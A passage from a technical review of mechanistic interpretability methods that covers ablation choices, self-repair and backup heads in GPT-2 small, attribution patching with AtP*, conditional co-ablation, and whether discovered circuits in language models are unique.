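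Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and this figure depends on whether the direction is then rescaled to unit length. Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as patching along the line that the remaining part spans, which requires rescaling. The output is then 5, and $h_3$ passes. But the supposedly illusory diagonal also passes, because in a network with a single output, the remaining parts of all directions that affect the output lie on the same line. The three-unit network therefore cannot show whether the test sorts directions correctly.

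Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 experiment. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A fall in the logit difference can look large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that reliably supplies half of it matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

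Patching the whole MLP seems to provide the best evidence in the dispute. If the MLP normally supplied the order of the names, replacing its entire activation should have moved the answer towards the other name, and it did not. The MLP could still contain two signals that cancel, which patching one direction separates. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two components that communicate. Wu and colleagues are still right that patching one direction reveals something true, namely what the network can do when its activations are set this way, but it does not show how the network normally represents the order of the names.

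Grant and colleagues later took a similar view. In one of their examples, a patch switches a small network to the intended class only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. In an extended version of that network, the same patch produces the intended class in one context and a different class in another. They conclude that whether it is harmful to move activations away from natural ones depends on the claim, and they recommend reporting the size of this shift and testing the patch in several contexts. They also reduced the shift by adding a penalty during the search for directions, which lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

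### Which removal suits which claim

The table lists claims that someone might make about a head in GPT-2 small and an experiment that bears on each.

| Claim | Suitable experiment |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on what the head adds, even if it adds the same thing to every prompt | Set the head to zero |
| The head carries information that differs between prompts of this kind | Resample its value from other such prompts |
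| The head carries the order of the names | Patch it from a prompt that differs only in their order |
| The network would do worse without the head's information | Optimal ablation |
| Restoring the head is enough to bring back the answer | Denoising |
| The head supplied the answer directly in the intact run | Replace its value and hold later components at their intact values |
| The network needs at least one of two heads | Remove both together and let later components react |

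Mean ablation takes less compute than resampling. McGrath and colleagues used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation because single replacements gave noisy results, whereas mean ablation needs only one run. It is a reasonable substitute if the average is close to values the component actually takes, as it was for Yavuz's 12 neurons. Neurons whose activations lie on a circle don't meet this condition.

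## Checking whether other components take over

If a researcher ablates a head using a suitable replacement value and the output barely changes, the head may have done nothing, or later components may have changed their behavior to compensate for its loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. To tell which happened, the researcher has to examine how the rest of the network responds, and often has to remove several components together.

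### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced this circuit backwards from the logits and found 26 attention heads. Some detect which name occurs twice, and others steer later heads away from that name. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, "backup name mover" heads that had played little part before began to copy the name instead. The circuit also contains two "negative name movers", which lower the correct name's logit.

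Gong and colleagues later measured this handover on sentences from one template. The logit difference on these sentences averages 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowers it by only 0.28. The table shows how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
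| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11 and the other 133 heads together gain 1.16. Gong and colleagues say the drop is small because of the backups, but on these figures the backups supply only about half of the recovery. The backups also already add 0.57 in the intact run.

Single ablations do not reveal any of this. The damage from removing each name mover separately adds up to 0.30, close to the 0.28 from removing them together, so their effects look additive. Removing the eight backups together also causes damage of only 0.30. But removing all eleven heads causes damage of 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted from the single ablations.

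### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a much larger model and on a different task. They ran a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a certain player plays. For each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded the direct effects again.

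In one of McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads for each one cut off. In the intact run, several late MLPs also lower the logit of the preferred answer, which they call erasure. After the ablation, these MLPs lowered it less.

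In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. On average, repair was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth. Later compensation was most predictable when layer 23 was ablated, with a linear fit to that layer's direct effect explaining 92 per cent of the variation between prompts. But almost all of this compensation came from MLPs that erased less, and hardly any from attention layers that did more, so the most predictable self-repair in this model involved almost no backup in the ordinary sense.

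Other components compensated more for ablated layers that had larger direct effects on the answer. This is a problem for ranking components by the damage their removal causes, because compensation shrinks the largest effects most.

### Negative heads that stop suppressing

Attention heads can erase too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the negative name movers, a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head responds by attending back to the first "love" and lowering the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this behaviour, copy suppression, accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect.

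In the test sentences, the name movers predict the correct name, "Mary", which also occurs earlier in the sentence, so the negative heads suppress it. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, and the logit of "Mary" recovers. McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total change.

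When the name movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while backup heads, which raise the logit of a name they attend to, attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both responses, and both reversals favour the right answer. The difference between the two kinds of head matters for attribution because a backup head could supply the name by itself, whereas a negative head can only stop lowering the name's logit.

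What triggers the backup heads is only partly known. McDougall and colleagues tested whether these heads respond to the part of the name movers' output that raises the right name's logit. They changed the later heads' input as if the name movers were missing, except that they kept this part. Most backup heads responded much as they did when the whole output was missing, so they must be reacting to something else that the name movers write.

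### Repair varies from prompt to prompt

These experiments used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the authors ablated single heads on a million tokens of general text, mainly in the Pythia models, a family of open language models. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

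Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Ablating the same head could trigger almost no compensation on one token and so much on another that the correct token's logit rose. One head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M often had a sizeable direct effect, but the damage from removing it was not clearly related to that effect. The 70 per cent that McGrath and colleagues found is therefore an average for certain layers and factual prompts, and is unsuitable for correcting an ablation result on a particular prompt.

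Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP comes after them. The explanation is normalisation, because the ablation changes the divisor. Rushing and Nanda show that if the divisor is $S$ in the intact run and $S'$ after the ablation, then for such a head

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

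Removing a head whose output is aligned with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller, so $S'$ is less than $S$ and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and the divisor falls by about 2 per cent, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the head's original contribution, even though no other component's output has changed.

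Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The normalisation divisor fell in 91 per cent of cases when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, 99 per cent when they used averages and 100 per cent when they used zeros. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but this figure is rough because they capped the share for each token between 0 and 100 per cent. The uncapped shares were too extreme to average.

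They also traced some of the erasure in MLP layers to small groups of neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head offset at least 10 per cent of that head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the components that take over on one prompt will also take over on another.

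Rushing and Nanda are fairly unworried about what this means for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important one will still stand out after losing, say, half of its measured effect. This reasoning is reasonable when repair is partial, but it fails when repair is complete, or for components near the cut-off.

### Gradient scores that allow for cancellation

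Ablating every component separately can take a lot of compute. A 70-billion-parameter model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes slightly. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activation's values on two prompts. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate every component's effect.

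*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows that this shortcut can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they do under self-repair. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and later components respond with −0.9, so the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates that response by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a remedy called GradDrop. It repeats the backward run once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the network in the example has ten layers and a single later layer produces the whole response. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives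 0.01. The score is (1.0 + 0.08)/9 = 0.12, so the component is no longer overlooked. AtP\* also corrects for attention weights so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients are misleading.

Kramár and colleagues compared these estimates with real patching in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects the original method had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another.

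AtP\* is designed to estimate total effects, so a component that others fully replace should get a low score even if the estimate is perfect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this but expect GradDrop to help a little, because one of its backward passes leaves out the compensating layer. GradDrop cannot help with a backup that has no effect yet, because blocking a layer's gradient treats that layer's output as fixed at its intact value, and a backup takes over only when that output is missing.

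### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing the main components first. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a primary set $P$ that the researcher already believes to be responsible for a behaviour, and it asks which other components matter more once $P$ is gone. Let $z_0$ be the network's logits in the intact run and $z_M$ its logits when a set $M$ is ablated. For each candidate component $u$, the method has four steps:

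1. Ablate $u$ alone and record the change in all the logits, $d(u) = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate it together with $u$, and record the difference, $d(u \mid P) = z_P - z_{P\cup\{u\}}$.
3. Reduce each list of changes $v$ to a single size,
$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \textstyle\sum_i p_i v_i$$
where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the intact run and the outer average is over prompts.
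4. Subtract the size of $d(u)$ from the size of $d(u \mid P)$. The result is the component's score, and it is large if the component matters much more after the removal.

The size in step 3 is a variance of the logit changes, weighted toward probable tokens. It is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, because the probabilities then stay the same. The researcher doesn't need to specify the right answer, and the method doesn't need gradients.

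A small example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose a network has a single output and four components. A and C each add 3 to the output, B adds 2 only when A is missing, and N never adds anything. The intact output is 6, and removing A lowers it to 5. With only one output, the square of the change can replace $\mathcal{E}$.

| Candidate | Effect with A present | Effect with A removed | Growth in squared effect |
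|---|---|---|---|
| B (backup) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C (always active) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| N (irrelevant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating components one at a time ranks C first and does not distinguish B from N. Ablating them after removing A distinguishes B from N but still ranks C above B. Only the increase in effect between the two tests identifies B as the backup.

### Why single ablations can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that no refinement of the single-component scores would solve this problem in every case. Their example is in effect the OR network in which A and B both copy X, with an extra node N that the output ignores. When X is 1, all three nodes have activation 1. The output can be written as $A + (1-A)B$, so its gradient with respect to B is zero when A is 1. Its gradient with respect to N is also zero, and ablating either B or N alone doesn't change the output. Any score that depends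 only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore be the same for B and N. But after A is ablated, ablating B turns the output off, while ablating N still has no effect.

The backup in this proof has a high activation throughout, so it is silent only in that it has no effect. The proof also covers only information about one component at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact run by comparing components with each other or by reading the weights.

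Conditional co-ablation does not distinguish the two OR networks either. In both, removing A increases B's effect from 0 to 1, so the score shows that B can take over from A but not whether B was already active.

A second result explains what the growth measures. Write $d(M) = z_0 - z_M$ for the joint effect of ablating a set $M$. The interaction between two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out, $I_{\{u,v\}} = d(\{u,v\}) - d(u) - d(v)$. For a set $T$ of any size, the general formula is

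$$I_T = \sum_{M \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|M|}\,d(M)$$

With this definition, the joint effect of any set is the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, where a single component's "interaction" is just its own effect. The effect of $u$ after the removal is $d(P\cup\{u\}) - d(P)$. Every interaction that doesn't involve $u$ appears in both terms and cancels. Subtracting the effect of $u$ alone then leaves

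$$d(u \mid P) - d(u) = \sum_{R \subseteq P,\ R \neq \emptyset} I_{\{u\}\cup R}$$

which is the sum of all interactions between $u$ and one or more members of the primary set. In the small example, removing A and B together lowers the output by 3, while removing them separately lowers it by 1 and 0. Their interaction is 2, exactly the growth in B's effect.

The larger interactions matter when there are several spare mechanisms. Suppose three nodes all copy X and the output is 1 if any of them is 1. Removing any one node or any pair has no effect, so a researcher who tests every pair will find nothing. If the primary set contains two of the nodes, removing it raises the effect of the third from 0 to 1. This growth is entirely a three-way interaction. However, the growth is a sum of interactions, and positive and negative ones can cancel, so zero growth doesn't prove that a component is unrelated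 to the primary set.

### Results on GPT-2 small

To test the method, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and checked how highly the method ranked the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. They scored this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5. The table compares conditional co-ablation with other ways of ranking the heads.

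| Ranking by | Network state | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\* | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in AtP\* | Both | 0.938 |
| Correlation of the head's output size with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last token to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

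AtP\*, the best attribution score in the intact run, reaches only 0.665. But the difference between AtP\* scores computed with and without the name movers works almost as well as conditional co-ablation. The gain evidently comes from comparing the two states, and which measure of effect is used matters much less.

The last two rows weaken the claim that backups are invisible in the intact run. A researcher who knows which heads are name movers can find most of the backups by looking for heads that are active at the same times. Another method is to look for heads that attend to the right name, which requires knowing what name movers do. Both measures find heads that resemble name movers, but showing that those heads would take over requires an intervention.

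The ranking is also less useful to someone checking heads from the top down than an AUC of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the eight backup heads are in the top eight, and about six are in the top twenty. Ranking heads by the ratio of the two effect sizes instead of the difference puts all eight in the top twenty, but the ratio can be unstable when a head has almost no effect in the intact run.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the network. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the logit difference and in overall change to the output. With these as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40, worse than guessing.

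They also tested whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight known backups at their intact outputs so that they could not respond, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation fixed instead lowered it by 0.90. This confirms that the selected heads help to maintain the answer, but a large drop doesn't prove that a head is a backup. The top eight heads from AtP\* included none of the known backups, yet holding them fixed lowered the logit difference by 1.36.

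A circuit should respond to the loss of the name movers as the full network does. The gap between the two responses was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for one with the eight known backups. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24. Wang and colleagues had not labelled four of those top eight heads as backups, but the smaller gap suggests that some of the four may belong in the explanation.

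### Results on other models and tasks

Only GPT-2 small has a published list of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested the method elsewhere without one. Within GPT-2 small, they used four kinds of head as primary sets, each with three forms of prompt. After removing a primary set, they measured how much repair each remaining head carried by holding that head at its intact output. Heads with higher scores tended to carry more repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.12, which is much too low for reliably predicting how much an individual head will compensate.

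They then tested eight other models, including Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In all eight models, removing this set along with the ten highest-scoring heads did more damage than removing it along with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7.

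AtP\*, which used only the intact network, averaged 6.9 on the same test. Conditional co-ablation did better than AtP\* in five of the eight models, so its large advantage on GPT-2 small has not carried over clearly. Qwen2.5-7B raises both averages, with a factor of 22 for each method. The test gives a high score to any head whose removal does damage, including one that was important all along, so it is not specific to backups.

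### Whether repair is an artefact of ablation

A network only processes the test sentences without its name movers when someone removes them. Rushing and Nanda warn that much apparent self-repair may therefore be a side effect of putting the network into states it wasn't trained for. Normalisation is a clear example. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation divisor fixed during the ablation.

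Gong and colleagues found that the growth in the backups' effects is not a product of normalisation or of one unnatural replacement value. When they held the normalisation divisor constant, the known backups kept about 80 per cent of this growth, while the average growth in the other heads' effects fell below zero. This raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. When they used averages, values from other prompts or random values instead of zeros, the AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.97.

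They also scaled the name movers' outputs down to zero, a quarter at a time. The average damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These steps are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on. This fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues that compensation is a proportional response already under way in the intact run, although averaging over heads and prompts could hide sudden changes in individual cases. The evidence supports the claim that these heads copy the name more as other heads copy it less, which is weaker than the word "backup" suggests, since a backup would stay idle until something failed.

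Networks do have to cope with damaged inputs in ordinary use. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Although the training sequences were all undamaged, the models could often still predict the next number after the researchers corrupted some of the earlier ones. Five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters also often answered questions correctly after Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or misspelled some of the words.

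To find where the recovery happened, they copied activations from the undamaged input into the damaged run, one position at a time. In the first layer of the ten-layer sequence model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the third or fourth layer this had reversed, and in the last layers almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed a similar shift. A simple classifier that used the language models' activations after the first layer predicted which damaged prompts would fail, with an average AUC of 0.78.

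Garg and Beck describe this as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A sequence that rises by two at every step repeats the same rule throughout, so a model can recover the rule from the undamaged numbers without having any spare components. Their results show that a model trained on clean data can tolerate damage it was not trained to handle, but they give no direct evidence that heads compensate for each other. Ablating up to all eight heads in one layer of the sequence model also left accuracy close to normal, but this accuracy is averaged over layers and could hide a layer that mattered a great deal.

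### Choosing what to remove first

Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to supply the primary set, which was easier for Gong and colleagues because others had already mapped the circuit they studied. In their tests, leaving name movers out of the set did little harm. The AUC was 0.94 with one name mover, 0.97 with two and 0.94 with all three. Unrelated heads were more harmful, since adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92 and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

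Single ablations are a poor way to choose the set, because repair can hide components that belong in it. Choosing components by their direct effects in the intact run is a better start. This would have identified the name movers, which contribute 2.52 of the logit difference even though removing them lowers it by only 0.28. But it would have missed the heads that detect the repeated name.

Once the set is fixed, the search takes little compute. Scoring 141 heads takes 283 runs over the prompts besides the intact run, and Gong and colleagues needed less than six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on a single graphics processor. Without a fixed set, the researcher would have to try combinations of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

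A search that has found one set of backups can still be incomplete. Removing the three name movers and all eight known backups still leaves a logit difference of about 1.27, so the rest of the network continues to favour the right name. A researcher can add the backups to the primary set and scan again, but a scan that finds nothing rules out only single components that would take over from that set on the prompts tested. It could miss two components that can each replace the other.

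## Checking whether the circuit found is the only one

A search for backup components starts from a known circuit, but a different search of the same network might have found another circuit that passes the same tests. In a very small network, researchers can check for others by testing every possible circuit. In a larger one, they can repeat the search with a penalty for reusing parts of the first circuit, or test every subset of a small group of components.

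### Enumerating every explanation of a small network

In 2025, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues gave what Bayat Makou and colleagues call the most systematic demonstration that explanations are not unique. They trained multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They examined two strategies that researchers use: finding a circuit and then working out what it computes, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for activations that could carry it out.

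Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also be aligned with the same network, meaning that interventions on the network had the effects each algorithm predicted. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

The number of perfectly faithful circuits can grow exponentially with the number of redundant nodes. The network in which A and B both copy X has three: A alone, B alone, and the pair. If $k$ nodes copy X and any one of them is enough, every non-empty subset works, which gives $2^k - 1$ circuits, or 7 for three nodes and 1,023 for ten.

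One circuit can have several interpretations even without spare nodes. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1. Its hidden node $h_1$ is 1 if at least one input is 1, and its other hidden node $h_2$ is 1 if both are. In ordinary runs, $h_2$ is never 1 while $h_1$ is 0, so those runs fit two rules for the output, "$h_1$ but not $h_2$" and "exactly one of $h_1$ and $h_2$". We can also label each hidden node with the opposite statement, for example by taking $h_2 = 0$ to mean that "not both" is true. With two output rules and two possible labels for each hidden node, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 interpretations. Forcing $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1 would show which output rule is right. The four remaining interpretations differ only in their labels, so counting interpretations can overstate how much is undecided.

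A series of posts on the same problem examines which tests help rule out candidate circuits. According to *how far can observation take us*, comparing inputs and outputs is not enough to choose between circuits, even on inputs well beyond the training distribution. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests narrow the candidates more than observation or intervention alone, but do not settle which connections belong to the circuit.

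Enumerating every possible circuit is infeasible for a language model, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. But experiments on small networks can still show what affects how likely a circuit is to be unique. In *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, researchers trained small networks on Boolean tasks while varying the architecture and the training method. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, which fits the finding of Doimo and colleagues that wide image classifiers contain more copies of the same information. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, were only weakly related to uniqueness, while task complexity predicted it strongly. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway even as their circuits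 became more redundant, so a network can have many circuits without having many pathways.

The weak effect of sparsity is disappointing, because training sparse transformers is one of the more promising ways to get small circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests whether sparse models have smaller circuits because they handle all of a task's sentence templates in the same way. They do not seem to, since they still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore come from neurons that each serve several purposes, rather than from a single algorithm for the task.

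### Searching for a circuit that avoids the first one

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, look for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They treat the model as a graph of about 32,500 edges, where an edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$ that determines how likely the search is to keep it. The search adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights, to minimise

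$$F + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 C + \lambda_3 P, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

$F$ is low if the circuit solves the task, $S$ is low if the circuit has few edges, and $C$ is low if the rest of the network cannot solve the task. The new term is the overlap penalty, $P$. $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set that earlier searches selected, and $\sigma(l_e)$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the chance of keeping edge $e$. $P$ therefore rises when the search reuses edges in $R$. The $\lambda$s weight the terms. Every edge outside the circuit carries zero, so the circuit has to solve the task without the rest of the network.

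For indirect object identification, the search found these two circuits.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of everything outside the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A circuit gets a sentence right if it makes the right name more probable than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other benchmarks, mostly about grammatical agreement, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent and scored at least 91 per cent.

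The penalty explains only part of these differences. Without it, two searches for indirect object identification from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent. Running the search once or twice would not show how many other circuits were available.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches with the penalty. The resulting circuits used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core, but the 11 edges look more like a small core. Each circuit contained only about 3 per cent of the model's edges, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and these 11 recurred in every search despite a penalty on reusing them.

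### Whether the intact model uses these circuits

Setting about 96 per cent of a model's edges to zero puts it in a state far from any it reaches in normal use. With so many subsets of edges to choose from, a search might find a mechanism that works in this state but that the intact model does not use. Chen and colleagues maintain that their circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active in normal operation. The weights are unchanged and the edges do carry signals in the intact run, but measuring a circuit's accuracy with the other edges set to zero, like patching a dormant direction, shows what the network can do rather than what it normally does.

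The reported results cast doubt on the idea that A and B are two independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46 per cent. If A and B were like two nodes that each copy X, B should still solve the task without A. B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the roughly 30,000 edges that belong to neither circuit may outweigh its contribution. The search also chose A partly so that the rest of the network would fail without it.

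The replacement value for deleted edges affects how much the circuits vary. Chen and colleagues tested ACDC, an older method that goes through the edges and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. They varied only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When deleted edges carried zero, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and 4 per cent of the edges found in any circuit were in all of them. When deleted edges carried values from other prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and this share rose to 29 per cent. Zero ablation therefore seems to account for much of the variety, though not all.

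How much circuits overlap also depends on what they have to reproduce. Another method, Edge Pruning, gives deleted edges values from other prompts. When Chen and colleagues trained it only to choose the right name, its two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent, which shows that very different circuits can arise without zero ablation. When they trained it to match the model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. Chen and colleagues regard this greater stability as only apparent, because matching every probability forces a circuit to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. But matching every probability is also a stricter test, which should exclude some circuits that reach the right name by a route the model does not use. We cannot tell from these figures which explanation is correct.

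Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect several circuits. They treat each edge's effect on the logits as a fixed vector, so a circuit's effect is the sum of the vectors of its edges. If there are more subsets of edges than distinguishable sums, some subsets must have almost the same sum. Two circuits whose logits are close enough will give the same answers. The theorem proves that these circuits agree with each other but assumes that they also agree with the full model.

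The counting argument also works only for small tests. The proof's simplified graph of GPT-2 small has 156 edges, so it contains at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Each additional logit that must match at least doubles the number of sums that the proof allows for. The argument therefore cannot guarantee a match on 156 logits, which is only 78 prompts with two names each. If anything, the argument supports the objection, because sums that happen to coincide on the test prompts would produce many circuits whether or not the model uses them.

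### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues kept only the edges shared by circuits from independent searches, and these 11 edges still scored over 90 per cent alone. They then tested subsets of the 11 and found a circuit of three edges that scored 86.7 per cent. It runs from the input to the MLP in the first layer, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

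This head is a negative name mover studied by McDougall and colleagues, and it works against the right answer in the intact model. The isolated head probably succeeds because it attends differently. It receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it cannot distinguish between positions and should attend equally to the whole prompt. Because the wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, a head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to would lower the wrong name's logit more. If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit solves the task in a way that the intact model does not, as the objection predicts.

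Chen and colleagues use the circuit to argue that no part of even the smallest core is indispensable. Removing any one of the three edges from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent, so the model usually scored the wrong name higher. Ablating edges one at a time would therefore give each almost no credit. It is unclear why the second removal does so much damage because, for example, once the head's connection to the output is gone, its value input can affect the answer only through the few components after the head.

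When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, the search could no longer find a circuit that scored above 80 per cent on the whole task. It did find good circuits after they separated the sentences by the order of the names. They conclude that the core seems indispensable only when indirect object identification is treated as a single task. But the separated tasks are easier. The answer is the first name in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to" and in every other sentence with that order, while in the other order it is always the second name. A circuit for one order can therefore succeed without detecting which name repeats, so it is not necessarily an alternative way of doing the original task.

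### Testing all the subsets of a group

Unlike a search over edges, testing every subset of a small group cannot miss alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes one such test, prompted by a demonstration from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the villain. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. This comparison showed that the group mattered, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

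Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify the main character as Simba before it can name the killer. Yavuz tested three smaller models and kept the questions that each answered with a sufficient margin, measured as the logit of the right answer minus that of the intermediate one. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from running the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

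| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Questions that two disjoint subsets can each flip | 3 | 7 | 7 |

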